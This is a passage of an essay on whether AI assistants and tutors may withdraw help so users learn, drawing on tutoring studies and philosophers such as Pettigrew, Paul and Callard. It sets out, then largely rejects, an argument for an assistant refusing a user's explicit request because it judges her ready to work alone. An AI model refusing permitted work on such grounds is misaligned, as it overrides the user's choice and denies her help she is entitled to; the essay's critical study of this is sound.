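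Students said they pressed the button because they needed help, lacked time, had poor self-control or were curious, among other reasons. Those who used it on every task averaged 66 in the course's supervised exams, compared with 72 or 73 for the others. The button may not have caused the difference, since students who were already struggling had more reason to press it. Time pressure explains only part of the button's use, since about half of the students who started on the final day pressed it, as did about half of those who started several days earlier.

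The kind of restricted help also matters. Eastwood, Denny and colleagues (*Guardrails or Roadblocks?*, 2026) randomly assigned 132 programming students to four AI tutors, none of which would write a complete solution. Two gave short, direct explanations and two only asked questions. One tutor of each kind could read the problem and the student's code.

The students rated from 1 to 5 how much their tutor had helped them complete the tasks. The question-only tutor that could read their code scored 3.53, while the other three scored between 4.12 and 4.27. Students may have been especially annoyed that a tutor could see their mistake and still only asked questions. The direct tutors' scores suggest that people can be satisfied with less than a full answer if what they get is informative.

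In that experiment, 15% of students said they had also used another chatbot, mostly because their tutor gave too little guidance. The share was 23% among those with the lowest-rated tutor, but the groups were too small to show a reliable difference. The true share of students who sought help elsewhere may be higher, because Eastwood and colleagues left out those who never used their assigned tutor.

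### Learning modes and what providers gain

In 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each added a mode for people who want to learn: study mode in ChatGPT, Guided Learning in Gemini, and a learning mode in Claude. These modes guide users through a problem with questions and explanations instead of just giving the answer. Anthropic also added a learning style to its programming tool, Claude Code. In this style, Claude Code leaves short pieces of a program for the user to write.

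Leaving part of the work to the user comes closest to both getting the task done and helping her learn. On a Friday, the assistant could write most of the analyst's query, leave her the line that selects the dates, and check her line before she runs the query. She would get her figures almost as quickly as before and still get some practice.

But a learning mode changes the kind of help, and fading would also mean reducing the help as she improved. The assistant would have to leave her larger parts of the query after she succeeded with small ones, and remember her progress the following week. Hou and colleagues compared six earlier designs for AI tutors and found that none reduced help after a success, although they mention one other tutor that can both increase and reduce its help. The designs they compared were mostly research systems, so the comparison doesn't establish what commercial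 learning modes do.

Companies have some reasons not to withdraw help gradually. If an assistant makes the analyst write her own date filter on a busy day, she can switch to a competitor's assistant and get the whole query. The company loses her business immediately, while any gain in her skill comes later and may lead her to use assistants less. The usual measures of success also don't include that gain. For example, the scores in OpenAI's memory tests would not rise if the analyst learned SQL.

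Other incentives favour fading. If the monthly fee is fixed, the company pays for the computing behind each answer without earning more, so a customer who needs fewer answers may be more profitable as long as she keeps subscribing. Someone who learns the basics may also bring harder and more interesting work to the assistant. And a company that sells to schools must satisfy buyers who care about exam results. A school can test its pupils without the tutor before it renews the contract, but the analyst would have to arrange her own test to find out whether her subscription was making her more skilled.

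## Who may decide that help should end

Suppose the analyst's assistant has good evidence at last. It has seen her write several queries alone, and Friday's figures need another of the same kind. She asks it to write the whole query. It estimates, correctly, that she could do this herself in half an hour and would learn something. The case for refusing her goes like this:

1. She would be better off if she were more skilled.
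2. She wants to be, or would want to be if she thought about it.
3. The assistant knows this, and knows that she is ready.
4. It may therefore withhold what she is asking for.

### Legitimate offloading

She might not be better off. Suppose she needs another 60 hours of practice to become fluent, and even then takes 15 minutes to write a query, when she could get one from the assistant and check it in 5. She will never recover the 60 hours, and each query she writes herself will take ten minutes longer. The skill would have to benefit her in some other way, perhaps by helping her spot errors or get a better job. It may well do so, but that depends on her plans and on what else she would do with the time. If she has thought about this and would rather spend the 60 hours with her children, it is legitimate for her to leave the queries to the assistant.

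Many people never think about how an assistant's help might hold them back, and the students in the Turkish trial did not notice that they had learned less. This is a good reason for an assistant to tell the user what she may lose by relying on it. Once she knows, she can weigh that loss better than the assistant can.

### What she would want if she thought about it

The second premise is easy to defend if the analyst has said that she wants to learn. Otherwise, it depends on what she would want. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a test for claims of this kind in their work on nudges, which are changes in how a choice is presented that leave every option open. A nudge passes if the person would afterwards judge herself better off because of it. Pettigrew (2022) specifies in *Nudging for changing selves* that she must have time to reflect and all the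 relevant evidence, and that her judgement must be free of temptation and errors of reasoning.

Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, objects that this approach assumes people have consistent preferences underneath their mistakes, whereas behavioural economists have found that people have no stable ranking of their options. The analyst may favour learning when she thinks about it on Monday and finished queries when she thinks about it on Friday, with no deeper preference to uncover.

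The intervention can also create the approval that is supposed to justify it. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, imagines that he doesn't want children but a government uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to make him adopt one. He comes to love the child so much that he is glad of what the government did, but this hardly makes its methods acceptable. Similarly, an assistant that refused to write the analyst's queries for six months might leave her proud of her SQL. If it had kept writing them, she might have spent those evenings learning the cello and been just as glad. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, accept that the test gives no unique answer when a choice changes the person this much. They suggest that the person's welfare might settle the matter, but for the analyst that raises the question of whether she would be better off again.

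*Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) distinguishes three groups of people. Some already have a clear preference and need help to act on it. Others have a problem with self-control. The third group would be content with either outcome, or would form a preference only as a result of the nudge. Appealing to what the analyst would want is reasonable if she has a clear preference or a self-control problem, but it gives no reason to choose for her if she would be content either way.

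Refusing her is also more intrusive than a nudge, because it takes away the option she chose, at least until she opens another assistant.

### From knowing to refusing

Even a perfect estimate of her skill would leave out most of what matters on a particular day. Her manager may have brought the deadline forward, or she may plan to practise on Sunday, when she has time to get stuck. She already knows these things, but the assistant would have to ask.

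Even if the system knew everything relevant, it wouldn't follow that it may refuse to help. A friend can be right that someone ought to walk to work and still have no right to hide her car keys. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* reports the philosopher Farbod Akhlaghi's argument that people have a moral duty not to interfere when others choose experiences through which they will discover who they become. His argument is about momentous choices, such as becoming a parent. Interfering in small choices may do less harm, but there is also less to gain from it.

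A defender of withdrawal could reply that no assistant is neutral, because one that produces finished queries whenever the analyst mentions Friday's figures also influences what she learns. This is a good point about requests that leave the kind of help open. If she writes "help me with Friday's figures", the assistant has to choose how to help, and it could reasonably start with an outline if she is learning SQL. But she has already chosen the kind of help she wants if she writes "give me the finished query".

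The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, lets context and a user's history override many default instructions without an explicit request, to avoid being paternalistic. A user's history can therefore replace a default that OpenAI chose for her, but letting it replace an instruction she has just given is a much larger step.

### The remedy can repeat the fault

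An assistant that keeps treating the analyst as a beginner puts an old estimate of her above what she wants now. An assistant that refuses to help her because it judges her ready does the same with a newer estimate, which may be more accurate but doesn't give it permission to refuse. By Yang's definition, the refusal would be relational schema lock-in unless she had authorised it.

Yang argues that people must be able to act differently from the earlier self an assistant has inferred, without having to correct its model first. They should be equally free not to become the later self it has predicted. Otherwise, a system designed to stop holding people back could start pushing them towards a future it has chosen from their records.

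Excessive help is harder for a person to detect than a refusal. If the analyst asks for finished queries and gets them, nobody has overruled her, but she may not notice for years that she isn't learning. If the assistant refuses, she knows at once and can object or leave. This is some reason to worry more about excessive help, since people are less likely to correct it themselves. But it is a stronger reason to tell her about the problem, and perhaps suggest that she try a query alone, than to refuse her.

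### The programmer who was glad to be refused

One of the public reports that Yang collected shows how a refusal can be legitimate. A programmer wanted to learn a project's architecture independently, so at the start they told an assistant not to write complete code. Later the programmer asked for a complete class, a self-contained unit of a program. The assistant kept to the original instruction and declined, which delighted the programmer.

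The assistant had an instruction that covered exactly this situation, so it didn't have to infer that the programmer would be better off or would want to learn. The programmer had also approved of the rule before it took effect, so the later approval can't be only a product of the refusal. But this is a single report, and someone in the same position who was furious about being refused might have had just as good a reason for that reaction.

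Whether the later request should cancel the earlier instruction depends on what kind of change occurred. The programmer's instruction worked like the app in an example from Pettigrew's 2021 paper. At 1pm, Pettigrew would most like to spend five minutes on social media, but would rather spend none than thirty. Once he logs on, he wants the full thirty. After he logs off, he returns to his original ranking. If he installs an app at 12:59 that will log him off after five minutes, he gets the result he favours both before and after the temptation.

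The drawback is that the app removes the option he will most want at 1:05. Pettigrew points out that if autonomy belongs to each temporary self, this reduces the user's autonomy at that moment, but perhaps not if it belongs to the whole person, who will largely endorse the arrangement. Pettigrew doesn't claim to know which view is right.

The instruction would fail exactly when the programmer needed it if every later request cancelled it immediately. But if no later request could cancel it, the programmer could never change their mind, even after taking over an urgent repair or deciding that the architecture wasn't worth learning. Pettigrew makes the same objection to theories that require people to follow their earlier plans exactly, and asks why "the dead hand of the past" should have so tight a grip.

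As a reasonable compromise, the assistant could mention the old instruction, ask whether it still applies, and comply if the person repeats the request. This is a weaker restraint than the app, but it may be strong enough. In Yang's investment experiment, participants whose assistant reopened their decision could get the letter at once by repeating their instruction, and about half of them still sent nothing. Because most temptations would pass overnight, someone who wants a stronger restraint could, for example, tell the assistant to wait until the next morning before lifting the rule, except in an emergency.

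Prior authorisation becomes less convincing the longer the change lasts. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a young Russian socialist expects to inherit a fortune and fears that wealth will change him. He tells his wife that if he loses his ideals, she should "think that I cease to exist". Suppose he inherits, changes his views and is content with them for thirty years. His wife would then have to choose between the wishes of the young man, who by his own account no longer exists, and those of the man he has become. The encyclopedia raises the same difficulty about people with dementia, since holding them to their earlier instructions may be like holding them to someone else's. In the programmer's case, one request for a complete class looks like temptation, but daily requests for a month look like a new preference.

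### Paul, Pettigrew and Callard

Three philosophers have given detailed accounts of how to make choices that may change what a person cares about. They wrote about people's own decisions, but their accounts are also relevant to what an assistant may decide on someone's behalf.

L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches a person something she could not have known without it and changes her central preferences. Paul (2019) gives the example of being invited to become a vampire. A human can learn all the available facts about vampires but not what it will be like to be one. In Paul's view, the person can't rationally choose by imagining how much she would enjoy the new life, but she can ask whether she wants to discover who she would become.

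Tomašev and colleagues cite Paul's work to argue against anchoring people to their current values, since this could prevent experiences that would change them. But Paul's work also gives a reason against letting an assistant make the discovery on someone's behalf. If someone's reason to change is to find out what the new life is like, a prediction that she will enjoy it cannot replace her decision.

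Other philosophers reply that people can know a lot in advance. Someone who has helped to raise a much younger sibling has some idea what being a parent is like. This objection is especially strong for ordinary skills, because the analyst can write queries for a weekend and find out whether she likes it. Paul's account is more relevant if she is considering a new career. Even then, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a wish for discovery doesn't help her choose between two careers that would both transform her.

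Pettigrew treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves, and the self who makes a decision as acting for the whole group. It should value each outcome by taking a weighted average:

value of an outcome = Σ weight of a self × value that this self gives the outcome

In one of his examples, he values staying child-free at 12 and becoming a parent at 8. If he became a parent, he would value parenthood at 128. If he gives his present self three quarters of the weight and his future self one quarter, parenthood scores 38. The child-free life scores 12, because his values would not change if he stayed child-free. So he should adopt, even though he currently prefers not to. Any weight above one thirtieth for his future self would give the same answer.

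A second example shows why it isn't enough to be glad of a choice both before and after making it. Here he values parenthood at 128 and a child-free life at 120. As a parent, he would value everything less, giving 12 to parenthood and 8 to the life he gave up. He would prefer parenthood at both times, but with the same weights, parenthood scores 99 and a child-free life scores 120. Likewise, the analyst might want to become a database engineer, never wish to go back, and still get much less out of her work than before.

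Pettigrew would allow a nudge if the weighted values favour it both before and after the nudge. This at least requires a helper to consider more than one version of the person. But Paul objects that it treats a person's future selves like strangers, and that combining 8 and 128 means little unless both selves measure value on the same scale. The scale matters a lot in the first example, where the future self's high number determines the result almost regardless of the weights.

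An assistant would also have to find out the weights. Pettigrew suggests learning them from what people say and from their past choices, and acknowledges that some people have never settled on any. The analyst's past choices could easily mislead the assistant. After a year of requests for finished queries, it might infer that she cares little about her future self, when she may just have been busy.

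Agnes Callard's account starts from people who are already trying to change. Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, explains it with two music students. Brad wants a good grade and doesn't care whether he comes to appreciate music. Jane also wants a good grade, but would reject any way of getting one that didn't also help her appreciate music. She can't yet explain why music is valuable, and she may have to promise herself chocolate to get through a symphony. Callard says Jane acts on a "proleptic" reason, which combines what appeals to her now with the values of the person she is trying to become.

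On Callard's account, someone who says she wants to learn SQL but keeps asking for the answer may still be sincere, because aspirants often need outside encouragement when their own motivation is weak. Callard calls them "characteristically needy people" who depend on teachers and other helpers, in a passage that the blog DemystifySci quotes. A tutor who holds back an answer may therefore be helping Jane do what she is trying to do, but would only be obstructing Brad. Both students attend the class and would welcome the chocolate, so an assistant would probably have to ask to tell them apart.

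Katsafanas doubts that aspiration requires a special kind of reason. He once hated running but did it because he liked being outdoors and clearing his mind, and he eventually came to enjoy the running itself. At each stage he had ordinary reasons to run, and they gradually changed. If he is right, the analyst's future love of databases gives her no special reason to learn about them today. Her wish to learn is one of her present reasons, alongside the deadline and her need for sleep, and an assistant has no obvious right to decide that it outweighs the others.

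### Four harder cases

An expert who has written queries for twenty years asks for a finished one an hour before a board meeting. She is certainly ready to work alone, so a rule that ends help at that point would deny it to her. But she has little to learn from writing this query, and a delay could do harm. Her skill might fade if she never practised, as may have happened to the doctors who used AI in colonoscopies. If that matters, she or her employer can schedule some unassisted work for a quieter week.

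A student revising for an exam has a better reason to accept a refusal, because she will have to take the exam without help. But a school's authority to make its own tutor withhold answers doesn't obviously extend to an assistant she uses at home. Refusing also isn't always the best way to help her. If she is still stuck the night before the exam, a worked solution may teach her more than another hint.

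Some people need help permanently, such as a blind person who relies on image descriptions. This may be harder to recognise when the person's skill is also growing. Suppose a programmer whose hands are paralysed dictates his decisions while an assistant writes and formats the code. As his instructions become more expert, the assistant could wrongly conclude that he no longer needs this help. It would also be a mistake to assume that less help would make him better off. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that research on how disabled people judge their own welfare makes comparisons between different lives look difficult. He should be able to mark this help as permanent without explaining why.

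In the last case, a woman told an assistant two years ago that she wanted to write her own short stories and asked it never to draft one for her. She has since lost interest and just wants a bedtime story for her son. On Pettigrew's account, her past self may deserve some weight, especially if she gave something up for the ambition, but it can't overrule what she wants now. On Callard's account, she is no longer an aspirant. The assistant could mention the old instruction once, in case she has forgotten it, and should then write the story.

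### Rules an assistant could follow

The simplest rule is to ask people what they want to achieve. The assistant could learn more about the analyst's goal from one question than from a year of her requests. But her goals conflict on Fridays, and any answer would go out of date, so the assistant would have to ask again from time to time.

Offering a choice with each request avoids that problem, because it always uses her present wishes. It could become very annoying, though, and someone with a self-control problem may choose the answer every time. The offer can also influence the decision. In Yang's experiment, 37 of the 61 participants whose assistant offered its opinion chose to hear it. Of those, 68% then wanted to suspend the investment instead of cancelling it, compared with 42% of those who declined. People who were already unsure may have been more likely to listen, so the opinion may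 not explain the whole difference. For routine work, supplying the query with a button beside it for trying the next one alone would be less disruptive.

Memories could also expire. After six months, say, the assistant would stop relying on the note about finished queries, or on the abandoned plan to write stories, without having to judge whether anyone had grown. Some entries should never expire, such as an allergy or the paralysed programmer's need for help. Expiry is most useful for preferences and for permission to refuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a similar argument that, because people can change profoundly, a life sentence without parole shuts out evidence a judge ought to consider later. A permission to refuse should have a review date for the same reason.

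Showing people their user model lets them correct it and could also tell them something useful. The analyst might like to know that her model lists her as able to write simple queries alone, and decide for herself what to do. But Andriella and colleagues warn that configuring a system takes effort, and that relying on people to do it disadvantages those who lack the time, confidence or technical knowledge. A right to edit the model therefore can't be the only protection. If the analyst asks for a finished query, she should get one even if she has never opened the settings.

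The remaining rule, withdrawal by consent, is the only one that permits an assistant to refuse an explicit request. The analyst might agree that until the end of June, except on Fridays, the assistant will give her only hints on queries that combine two tables, and that she can lift the rule by asking twice. The agreement is easy to reverse. This fits the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's advice, reported in the encyclopedia, to approach life-changing decisions in small steps that leave a way out, as when a couple live together before they marry.

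Under this rule, some people who would have been grateful for a refusal will never agree to one, and they will learn less than they could have. An assistant can still point out what they may be missing and offer them a first exercise. Schools and employers can require unassisted work where they have the authority, but they should say that the requirement is theirs so that people know whom to ask to change it.
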